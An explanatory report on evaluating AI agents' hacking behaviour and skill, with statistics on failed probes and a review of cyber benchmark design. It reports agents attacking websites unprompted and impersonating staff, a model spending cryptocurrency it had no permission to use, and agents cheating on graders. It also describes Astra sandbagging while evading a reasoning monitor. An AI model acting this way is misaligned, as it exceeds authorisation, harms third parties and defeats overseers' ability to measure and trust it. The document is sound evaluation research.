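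Clear rules dealt with most of the problem, which partly supports the claim by people who run hacking agents professionally that guardrails and rules of engagement deal with it. Four attacks in 49 runs is still a lot for an agent that somebody intends to run thousands of times, though these were the worst scenarios AISI had, and the safeguards were off.

Astra often wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues say this may explain part of the increase from one model to the next. They add that Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that some of the mistakes it reported in the simulation were not mistakes.

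Other tests of the same model give very different figures. Gooding reports that in an earlier version of AISI's test, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in only 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly prohibited internet access. OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within the authorised target reverses the ranking, with Sol going beyond the target 48% of the time and Astra never doing so. OpenAI has since added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Both rankings can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations and propensity depends on the situation.

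### How far a failed probe should move an estimate

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a crude failure should change an estimate of a model's skill. The calculation starts with the prior, which is how likely a claim about that skill seemed before the failure. It also needs two likelihoods, which are how probable the failure would be if the claim were true and if it were false. All the numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic.

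Let *H* be the claim that a certain model can breach hardened networks when somebody directs it to, and let *E* be the evidence. Then

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) × P(not *H*)]

Take a prior of 20%. A report now comes in that an agent running on this model sent a crude probe to a public website and failed. Suppose the chance of such a report is 0.30 if the model can breach hardened networks and 0.25 if it can't. The two are close because a strong model can fail crudely for all the reasons other than lack of skill. The result is

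0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 23%

so the report has raised the estimate by three percentage points.

Now suppose that instead the model produced a working attack chain against a hardened target. A model with the ability might do this in half of all serious trials, so the likelihood is 0.50. For a model without the ability the figure should be close to zero, but the target may have been weaker than it looked, or a person may have helped, so allow 0.01. This gives

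0.50 × 0.20 / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80) = 0.10 / 0.108 ≈ 93%

The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is 1.2 for the crude probe and 50 for the working chain. A sceptic could dispute any of these numbers without changing the conclusion much. For example, someone who thinks a strong model would usually choose a cleverer attack might swap the two likelihoods for the crude probe. The estimate would then fall to 17%, which is still close to its starting value. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a report of a crude probe should raise or lower the estimate.

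A failure in a serious, directed trial is more informative because somebody has given the model tools, time and a reason to try hard, which rules out most of the alternative explanations. With the same likelihoods for a working chain, the chance of failing to produce one is 0.50 for a model with the ability and 0.99 for a model without it, so a failed trial lowers the estimate that the model has the ability from 20% to 11%.

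Ten crude probes by agents running on the same model, with similar tasks and the same few tools, are closer to one observation repeated ten times than to ten independent observations. If they were independent, and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, together they would raise the estimate to about 61%. Because they overlap so much, they should raise it by less.

### What an agent has to know before it tries

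Some people will think 23% is too low, because deciding to hack takes knowledge. An agent that tries SQL injection has to know the technique, see that it might work on the page in question, and write suitable input. It also has to keep working on a blocked task long enough to think of this. A weaker model would have reported failure or made up an answer. On this view, the attempts are evidence of growing capability, and their failure matters little.

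Irregular traced the attacks that agents made without being told to in its experiments to standard tools, common kinds of prompt and the broad security knowledge that current models have. A model without that knowledge could not have made the attacks. They show that agents can at least start an intrusion by themselves.

Attempting SQL injection takes little knowledge. hCaptcha, which sells tools for telling people from bots, tested consumer browser agents, including ChatGPT Atlas, and reports that they often attempted SQL injection without the user asking. The company profits from worry about bots, but the finding is plausible because the technique is so well known.

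A model needs hacking knowledge to attempt an attack, but greater skill does not reliably lead to more attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, the highest of the models compared. Yet it never delivered malicious code in the supply-chain simulation.

The invented example can show how much to concede. The likelihood of 0.25 assumed that models unable to breach hardened networks could at least send a crude probe. Suppose a third of them couldn't. The likelihood then drops to about 0.17, and the same failed probe raises the estimate from 20% to 31% instead of 23%. That difference is real, but 31% is still far below 93%. The concession also shrinks each year, as fewer models are too weak to send such a probe.

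It should be larger for the agents that targeted Epoch AI. They recognised a copy of a website, found their way back to the original, shared techniques on a message board and impersonated real employees. Far fewer weak models could do all that than could try a basic SQL injection such as "or 1=1".

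## What counts of attempts and failures can show

Reports of failed attempts usually include a count, such as the 13 attack requests that agents sent to Library and Archives Canada. Public counts rarely meet the conditions that would justify concluding from a run of failures that agents are unlikely to succeed, or from a rising number of reports that they are becoming more aggressive. People tend to draw these conclusions, and either can be right.

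### What zero successes prove

Suppose an agent makes *n* attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A large *p* makes a long run of failures unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* for which the run would happen less than 5% of the time, which gives an upper bound:

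(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For larger samples this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on *p* | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Ten failures therefore rule out very little. An agent that succeeds one time in four would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Surgeons have the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that hasn't yet occurred. For samples above 30, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended 3/*n* as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for that risk, where *n* is the number of operations.

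A common way of calculating error bars for AI tests takes the standard error of a success rate to be the square root of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*, where *p̂* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of attempts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this is zero when a model has no successes, so the error bar vanishes and the model wrongly appears certain never to succeed.

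Mistaking the upper bound for an estimate of the success rate can cause trouble, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound to be on the safe side may make later calculations worse, and recommends also using everything else that is known. Suppose a security team has tested one danger 1,000 times and another 30 times, with no successes in either. If the team ranks them by their upper bounds, the second looks about thirty times worse only because it was tested less.

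### Thirteen requests to one archive

Putting the 13 Canadian requests into the formula gives an upper bound of 21%. That figure is meaningless, mainly because the requests were not independent. They all went to the same search service and used only a few techniques. If the service treats all input as plain text, every SQL injection will fail, so the tenth failure provides almost no information beyond the first.

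Statisticians often allow for this by replacing *n* with a smaller effective number of attempts, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between attempts. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 13 requests count as fewer than two independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 80%. If *ρ* is 1, they count as one, and the bound is 95%. We can't estimate *ρ* from the failures alone, because all the outcomes are the same. The usual correction for related test questions doesn't help either. Bowyer and colleagues found it unreliable in small samples, and with zero successes it gives an error bar of zero.

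Even if the requests had been independent, the 21% would apply only to further requests of the same kind to the same service. Estimating how often such probes work in general would require a sample of websites. Cable and colleagues' two September reports cover five, and the exploits apparently failed on all of them. Five failures out of five would give an upper bound of 45% on the success rate, but the sample leaves out the Medicare portal, which an agent did get into, so the bound doesn't hold for agents in general.

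### Comparing two small samples

Controlled tests have these problems to a lesser degree, but the expensive ones often have few runs. In a realistic example, one model completes an attack on a practice network in 3 of 10 runs and a newer model does so in 6 of 10. With so few runs, this difference doesn't establish that ability has doubled.

The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. These intervals overlap widely, but that alone doesn't settle whether the two rates differ. Fisher's exact test compares the rates directly. Given nine successes in total, it calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly between two equally able models. That would happen about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37), so the result is weak evidence of improvement. It isn't evidence that the models are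 equal either, because the intervals are consistent with the newer one being several times better. With the same proportions from 30 runs each (9 and 18 successes), the probability would be about 4%.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact interval tends to be too wide. The Wilson intervals here are somewhat narrower, at 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that, on pass-or-fail data from real evaluations with 15 items, 95% Wilson intervals contained the true rate 96% of the time, compared with 86% for intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data. Ten runs are still too few to tell these two models apart, whichever formula is used.

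The first model's 3 successes in 10 attempts show that it can complete the attack, provided the test was sound. For many security decisions, that matters more than the exact success rate, because an attacker can try again.

### Many tries and many copies

If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose *p* is 0.5%, an invented figure, and *k* is 700, about the number of agents that joined the July attack on Hugging Face. The chance of at least one success is then 97%. Yet someone who tested such an agent 100 times would have about a 61% chance of seeing no successes. A test can therefore easily miss an ability that becomes dangerous when a company runs hundreds of agents at once.

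The 97% figure is right only if the agents fail independently, but copies of one model have the same training and tend to overlook the same things. Suppose the 0.5% is an average over ten websites. The model recognises the flaw on one of them, where each copy has a 5% chance of exploiting it, and no copy will ever break into the other nine. Seven hundred copies will almost certainly break into the first site, so the chance of a break-in at a site picked at random is about 10%, not 97%. Running more copies wouldn't get into the other nine sites, though a different model might.

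Communication between agents can have the opposite effect. Suppose an attack has two steps, and an agent has a 1% chance of completing each. If 700 agents work separately, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both steps, and the chance that at least one does is about 7%. If the first agent to complete step one tells the others how, and they all then try step two, the chance that at least one completes the attack rises above 99%. Agents shared a workaround in much this way on the deliberately vulnerable copy of Epoch AI's website.

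The number of agents in an attack is hard to interpret without knowing how different they were and whether they could talk to each other. Seven hundred failures by isolated copies of one model might all result from the same blind spot. If the copies had pooled their findings, the same number of failures would be better evidence that the target was secure, at least against that model.

### How reports can rise while agents stay the same

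The number of attempts that the public hears about in a given period is

reports = *N* × *r* × *q*

where *N* (tasks) and *r* (attempts per task) are the same as in the sum for expected harm, and *q* is the share of attempts that somebody both detects and discloses. *N* grows with the number of agents running, and only *r* describes how the agents behave. In this invented example, it doesn't change:

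| | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks (*N*) | 10 million | 25 million |
| Attempts per task (*r*) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attempts | 100 | 250 |
| Share detected and disclosed (*q*) | 2% | 8% |
| Reports | 2 | 20 |

Reports rise tenfold because companies run more agents and more people are looking for attacks. If a new model in the second half-year had attacked half as often, reports would still have risen fivefold, and newspapers would presumably have described a growing problem.

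The share of attempts that gets reported almost certainly grew in the autumn of 2026. Volunteers began publishing their own findings soon after Cable and colleagues released their data. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page lists three volunteer posts from the first half of October. One describes models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok trying to get past bot checks during benchmark runs; for the other two, the model and the operator are unknown. Another informal group, Swarmchasers, found agents on Tencent's cloud platform that were probing a Chinese map service to learn which entrance of Chengdu Zoo most people use. According to Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*, an opinion column, the group expects "more undiscovered fleets all over the internet". When a volunteer finds an old request in a public dataset, the number of reports rises even though no agent has done anything new.

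New reporting rules could have an even larger effect. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a scheme, proposed by technology companies in August, that would require members to report certain near misses as well as successful intrusions. If companies adopt it, they would start to report some failed probes they now keep private, and the count could jump within weeks. The data would improve, particularly since members would also have to preserve prompts and records of what the agents did, but anyone comparing counts from before and after would need to allow for the change in reporting.

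Delays in discovering and disclosing incidents also distort the trend. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, compiled a list of 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Sometimes the AI developer itself doesn't know about an incident for months. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that on 26 June an OpenAI model spent test cryptocurrency from an account it had no permission to use, which OpenAI discovered on 25 September. A chart of incidents by the date they happened will therefore undercount the most recent two or three months. Charting them by publication date instead would put the attempts of May and June in September.

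Incident lists don't supply the missing *N*. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, which gives each reported incident a permanent number and links its source, says it "does not provide deployment base rates". Nobody can calculate an incident rate from a list without knowing how many tasks agents completed without incident.

### Did the agents escalate?

Cable and colleagues describe a shift from possible look-ups in November 2025 to workarounds in March 2026 and exploit attempts in May and June. This is a change in the kind of behavior, which is a more careful claim than saying that attempts are rising. They say the change is consistent with learning in training but does not prove it.

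Growing public interest can't easily explain the sequence, as it might with a count of news reports, because the researchers looked back through urlquery.net's records for the whole period. But the number of requests changed a lot over that period, and rare behaviour is more likely to turn up in a large sample. The dataset has about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. They include 19 attack requests on New Mexico and Data USA and a few on the Australian institute, or very roughly one in 1,500. If that rate had never changed and agents had made 300 requests in November (an invented figure), the chance of finding no attacks that month would be about 82%. The real chance would be even higher, because the attacks came in clusters on three tasks. We would therefore expect to find no attacks in November even if the agents hadn't changed.

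November is also the weakest part of the sequence because Cable and colleagues say they are less confident that the same agents made that month's requests, which were for theme-park statistics and Thai government data. Without November, the sequence covers only about three months.

The tasks may have become harder, too. On 6 March, the agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics went from making a plain request to putting a program in a web address within a single task. An agent can evidently move from look-ups to workarounds without further training. If the developer gave its agents more questions whose answers were on sites that blocked them in May, the same model would have looked more aggressive that month.

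The best evidence for learning is that the technique of 6 March appears in thousands of requests starting in mid-April. Agents did not pick it up from the German programming wiki that they later used as a message board, because their activity there began on 24 May. Training that rewarded agents for finding answers would explain the spread well, since it would reinforce whatever worked. However, a developer could also produce thousands of such requests by running the March model on many more tasks. The traffic collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki, probably because someone stopped the agents or cut off their access. The volume of requests at any given time may therefore depend more on the operator than on the model.

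It is therefore plausible that the agents learned during training, and the April evidence makes this somewhat more likely. But the sequence is almost no evidence that they became better hackers. The May and June exploits were standard, and writing a program into a web address in March arguably took more ingenuity.

The company that ran the agents could find out whether training changed how often they attack. It would need logs sorted by model version, including versions saved partway through training, and the number of tasks each version attempted. It could then give an early and a late version the same tasks, tools and blocked pages, and compare how often each one attacks. If the late version attacks more often, training has changed the behaviour. If the rates are the same, the explanation lies in the tasks or the scale. Outsiders can't make this comparison from published incidents, because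 the exact model and version are disclosed for only 12% of those on Manifold's list.

To have a four-in-five chance of telling a rate of one attack per 1,000 tasks from a rate of two, the company would have to run each version on about 24,000 tasks. It would need far fewer if it chose tasks that are especially likely to provoke attacks, but it would then learn less about ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's July figures come from a small, specialised sample. Willison quotes the institute as saying that its 122 attempts covered two cyber challenges. If the 19 unsanctioned actions all came from different attempts, the rate was 16%, with a Wilson interval of 10% to 23%, and this estimate applies only to those two challenges.

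In a published comparison, OpenAI ran simulations of the same 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, and counted flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Gooding reports 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. If the flags were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, so the difference is very probably not due to chance.

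That reason could still be detection. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop may come from a lower *q* rather than a lower *r*. The total combines many kinds of misbehaviour, and Gooding notes that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. Anyone using such data to study intrusions would have to count those flags separately.

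## How tests of hacking ability are designed

In a controlled test, the testers direct an agent to attack, give it tools and time, and record what it does. They therefore know most of what outsiders have to guess about an attempt on a public website. But the conditions they choose can change a model's score severalfold.

### The threat to be modelled

Testers have to decide which attack they are worried about. A company that fears misuse by amateurs should test its product as sold, safeguards included, with a beginner writing the prompts. If it fears that a foreign state will steal the model, it needs to know what experts could do with the safeguards removed.

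OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places a model at the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability if it meets either of two conditions. Both involve hardened targets, which have current patches, strong access controls and no deliberately planted weakness. The first condition is that the model can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish when a person supplies only the goal. Testing for the first requires well-defended software with no known way in, and testing for the second requires something closer to a whole network. A model might meet only one condition, so testers need both kinds of task to rule out the Critical level.

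### A ladder of tasks

Capture-the-flag tasks are the most basic tests, although the hardest of them defeat most human teams. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes entering GPT-5 in live competitions. One puzzle consisted of 19 signed messages and the source code of the program that had signed them. The program hid its secret key behind random noise, but the noise contained more zeros than ones, and GPT-5 used that bias to recover the key. The organisers had written the puzzles for the event, so GPT-5 can't have memorised the answers.

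Such puzzles are cheap to run and easy to mark. Solving one shows that an agent has a particular skill in a setting where the designer has guaranteed that a solution exists and supplied everything the agent needs. An agent that fails easy puzzles would probably struggle with real attacks of the same kind. The puzzles are no longer informative for the strongest models. OpenAI has retired its own set as saturated, meaning its models solve nearly all of it.

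At the next level of difficulty, agents have to build exploits for known vulnerabilities. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The agent gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to use the flaw to take control of the program. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used this benchmark in July for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. Agents start with an input that triggers the flaw but, by default, don't get the patch. *CyberGym* (2025) is easier because the agent only has to trigger the flaw.

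In one ExploitGym task, GPT-5.4 received a five-line program that crashed a debugging version of V8 but produced a harmless error in the release version. GPT-5.4 worked out why, found a way to read memory it shouldn't have had access to, and eventually ran a command of its choosing. Such a success shows that the agent can exploit a published flaw, which matters to anyone who installs patches late, but not that it could have found the flaw itself. Failure is ambiguous, because some of the flaws may not be exploitable by anyone, and Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task.

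Finding new vulnerabilities in real software is harder still. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, in which the agent gets current off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal that testers can verify. Nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a way in beforehand. For example, GPT-6 Astra found that an app with permission only to read text messages on an up-to-date phone could also change or delete them. Success is strong evidence of ability because nobody told the agent how to get in, but failure is weak evidence because there may be no way in that anyone could find within the budget. Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty, but its predictions are evidently rough, because Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones.

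The most demanding tests are multi-step cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. An agent might start on one office computer, find a password in a forgotten script, use it to log in to a file server, and then work towards a database of salaries. SpecterOps (2026), a security company that built ranges for AISI, says that ranges require long-term reasoning and movement from machine to machine. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage scenarios, also tests whether an agent can recover when a step fails. Completing a range shows that an agent can sustain an attack, at least on a network designed to be solvable. When an agent fails, it matters where it stopped, because it may lack only one of the necessary skills.

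### Access, tools and budget

Testers can isolate one skill by giving an agent more information at the start. For instance, if the agent already has the patch, it can't fail because it didn't find the flaw. With less information, the test is more like an attack by an outsider. ExploitGym and CyberGym let testers add or withhold individual pieces of information to measure how much each one helps.

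Testers also decide which of the target's defences to leave on. Wang and colleagues first ran ExploitGym without standard defences, such as randomising where a program's parts sit in memory. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, solved 157 tasks. When they repeated those tasks with the defences on, it solved 45. GPT-5.5's total fell from 120 to 21. Switching defences off reveals an emerging skill earlier but gives a worse idea of what would happen to a real target.

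Choosing tools and prompts is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. Using the same setup for every model makes comparisons fair, but tuning it to each model gives a better estimate of the threat, since attackers will tune theirs. Lee and Brumley tested GPT-5.5 both ways. In the common setup, it never gained full control of V8. In Codex, OpenAI's own tool for running agents, it did so on one flaw, and the average run cost $10 instead of $51. They also tried sending agents reminders during the run, such as a reminder to submit whatever they had so far. With reminders, GPT-5.5 reached the middle of the attack on 22 flaws instead of 13. With the same reminders, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early in technical errors.

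A test can limit the money, time or steps an agent uses. Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They argue that a spending limit penalises expensive models and a time limit penalises those on slow servers. A turn limit isn't perfectly fair either, since some models write about three times as much per turn as others. A time limit makes more sense for testing whether an attacker could finish before being noticed.

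Testers should check whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out, whatever unit the budget is measured in. Wang and colleagues extended their limit from two hours to six for two models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of its completed tasks in the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, so the two-hour limit had understated its ability.

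### Safeguards and number of runs

Whether safety filters are on affects the score more than any other design choice. GPT-5.5's 120 successes came with OpenAI's filters off. When the filters were on, they blocked every attempt made with the usual prompt, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools. The first result applies to someone who gets past the filters or has approved access, and the second to an ordinary customer who doesn't try to disguise the request.

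A model can still refuse tasks after its filters are switched off, because it also learns to refuse in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks this way. In its biology tests, OpenAI accounts for such refusals by also calculating a score that counts each one as a success. The same method gives GPT-5.4, which succeeded on 54 ExploitGym tasks, a range of 6% (if every refusal counts as a failure) to 10% (if every refusal counts as a success). Testers can narrow such a range by using a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse.

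With a fixed budget, testers can run many tasks once or a few tasks many times. Wang and colleagues made one attempt at each task, which gives a broad picture but little information about reliability on any one flaw. Lee and Brumley made three attempts and counted anything the model achieved in any of them, which suits threats where the attacker can try again. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. Publishing both figures lets readers use the one that fits their situation.

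### Partial credit

ExploitBench gives partial credit by dividing an attack on V8 into 16 achievements in five stages: reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, controlling memory inside V8's sandbox (a walled-off area), controlling memory outside it, and taking over the program. For each of four models, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each stage in at least one of three runs. The last column counts only the final achievement, running code supplied by the agent.

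| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Memory inside sandbox | Memory outside sandbox | Ran own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

On a pass-or-fail test, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 would all have scored zero. Scoring the intermediate stages distinguishes a model that rarely triggers a flaw from one stopped only by the sandbox. It also gives some warning, because a model that often gets that far may need only one more improvement to escape the sandbox.

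Easy steps earn as much credit as hard ones, which is a problem because nine of the 16 achievements come before the model escapes the sandbox. A model could therefore earn 56% of the credit on every flaw without escaping. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it typically controlled memory inside the sandbox by turn 60 and finished between turns 110 and 200.

The arithmetic is the same for any attack chain. If *p*₁ is the chance of completing the first step, *p*₂ the chance of completing the second once the first is done, and so on up to step *n*, then

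chance of finishing = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

average steps completed = *p*₁ + *p*₁*p*₂ + … + *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ

In a hypothetical attack made up of a chain of ten steps, an agent has a 95% chance of completing each of the first eight and a 10% chance of completing each of the last two. It completes 6.5 steps on average but finishes the attack in less than 1% of attempts. If a new model raises the chance on each of the last two steps to 90%, the average rises only to 7.5 steps, but the chance of finishing rises to 54%. Someone who tracked only the average number of steps would miss how much more dangerous the agent had become.

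Publishing the success rate at each step avoids both mistakes. Lee and Brumley found that four of the models usually stalled between triggering a flaw and controlling memory, and four others usually stalled when they had to escape the sandbox. Many runs stalled with plenty of turns left, so more turns alone would probably not have helped them get further.

Tests also have to verify each step, because agents sometimes wrongly claim success. ExploitBench uses a program for this, which might, for example, hide a random number in memory that the exploit has to read back. In ExploitGym the agent has to retrieve a secret string, and a second AI agent then judges whether the first used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 retrieved the string in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120. The lower number is better for comparing models on the same problem, but the higher one is closer to the real threat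 because attackers can use any flaw that works.

### Comparing agents with people

A comparison with human hackers means more to a hospital administrator than a benchmark score, which means little, but the comparison needs care. GPT-5 finished 25th among the 368 teams that solved at least one puzzle in one of the competitions that Reworr and colleagues entered. It solved the signature puzzle in 35 minutes, while the fastest team took 25 minutes and the median team took 5 hours and 52 minutes. The human times were counted from when the organisers published the puzzle, so they include meals, sleep and work on other puzzles. GPT-5 also had some help from a person, who passed it the puzzles and sometimes showed it an error message.

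A model's cyber time horizon is the length of hacking task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50% horizon of three hours completes about half of the tasks that take an expert three hours, however long the model itself takes. Time horizons give scores from different tests a common unit, but they depend on good estimates of human time, which are expensive to obtain for long attacks.

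### Why a score can be too low

Poor elicitation, small budgets and refusals all lower scores, and a model's own judgment about when to stop can too. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. In the transcripts, Opus 4.7 often gave up after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. It may have been right in some cases, but it's impossible to tell which ones from the score.

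Faulty tests can also limit scores. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, another test on browser engines, couldn't reliably trace which part of the code had caused a crash, which limited how high any model could score. An exploit that works on a test machine today may also fail after a software update, so Lee and Brumley kept every component at a fixed version.

Deliberate underperformance is much harder to rule out. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. The experiment is evidence that Astra can do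 this when instructed, but not that it tends to do so on its own.

Recognising a test can change a model's result in either direction. The model might hold back, or it might attack more freely, as Astra sometimes did in AISI's supply-chain simulation because it thought nothing was real.

OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. That is reasonable with respect to elicitation, but other faults in a test can raise a score above what the model would achieve against a real target.

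### Why a score can be too high

When testers plant a weakness, the agent benefits from knowing that one exists, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks on a system that has none within reach. Testers may also remove a barrier. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Astra took control of a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. A complete attack on an ordinary browser would also have had to escape that sandbox.

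Most ranges and benchmarks also lack defenders. An agent can try thousands of passwords or set off every alarm without anyone disconnecting it. Testers can partly correct for this by recording the alarms and working out when a competent security team would have stepped in.

Models can remember flaws from their training data. In one ExploitBench task, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw disclosed in 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, and used it to take over the program. This is a real skill, since an attacker could do the same to an unpatched system, but it is little evidence of the risk to patched software.

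Agents also cheat. In early versions of ExploitBench, an agent could have read the marking program's secrets from the disk or made V8 exit with a code that looked like a crash, so Lee and Brumley closed both routes. Tests sometimes leak information by accident. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out the working proteins among five candidates without knowing how many there were. Unfinished versions of the model worked out that there was only one because the name of a setting on the test machine contained "single_true".

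### One model, 100% and 39%

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of the flaws used in the test, so it built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after that data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version.

Memory may not explain the whole 61-point difference, because OpenAI also changed other things about the test. The original test uses a stand-alone copy of V8, while the new one also includes official releases of Chrome. Some of the new flaws may not allow a full takeover under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible.

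The scoring seems to differ too. On the original benchmark, OpenAI made five attempts at each flaw and gave full credit if any attempt took over the program. On the new one, 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, so the figure can't be a count of flaws that Astra exploited at least once. It looks like an average over several attempts. If Astra had an independent 39% chance on every attempt, it would succeed at least once in five tries on about 92% of flaws. Real attempts are not independent, and some flaws are much harder than others, so the difference in scoring surely matters less than this. Still, memory probably explains less of the gap than a direct comparison of the two scores would imply. To isolate the effect of memory, OpenAI would have to test old and new flaws of similar difficulty on the same target with the same scoring.

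Sol scored 5.5% on the new version, but OpenAI says the 300-turn limit lowered this result, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra therefore scored between three and seven times as high as Sol on the new flaws, compared with 1.3 times as high on the old ones. The original test had become too easy to show how far apart the models were.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

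METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found that Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the horizon to over 270 hours.

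Each rule makes an assumption about what Sol could have done honestly. The first assumes that it would have failed every task on which it cheated, and the second that it would have solved them all. Leaving those runs out looks like a fair compromise, but it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. A strong model's horizon depends mainly on long tasks, because it solves nearly all the short ones. R&D World reports that this method gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR regarded none of the three figures as a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, which is worth knowing, though the post hardly flatters OpenAI's model.)

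Cheating is a worse problem in hacking tests because the cheat may itself be a hack. An agent that breaks into the marking program has not done the assigned exercise, but it has shown some hacking ability. Testers should therefore report honest successes, cheats and failures separately, and describe what each kind of cheat involved. Reading an answer left in an open folder takes no skill, but breaking into a properly secured marking program might take more skill than the exercise.

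### Reading a failed run

Testers can usually find the cause of a failure in the transcript, which records the agent's commands, the replies to them and any reasoning it wrote. The best approach is to start at the last step the marking program verified and read what the agent did with the rest of its budget.

| Cause | What the transcript contains | What to do with the run |
|---|---|---|
| Broken test | A known solution fails too, or a tool returns the same error whatever the agent sends | Repair the test and repeat |
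| Refusal or filter | The agent declines, or a filter stops it before it has done much | Count separately, and repeat without safeguards to measure capability |
| Budget too small | The agent was still completing new steps when time ran out | Repeat with a larger budget |
| Giving up | The agent declares the target secure with most of its budget unused | Repeat with an instruction to continue |
| Cheating | The agent goes after the answer or the marking program | Report separately |
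| Possible deliberate failure | The agent makes mistakes that it avoids on similar tasks | Repeat with different prompts, and treat the result as uncertain |
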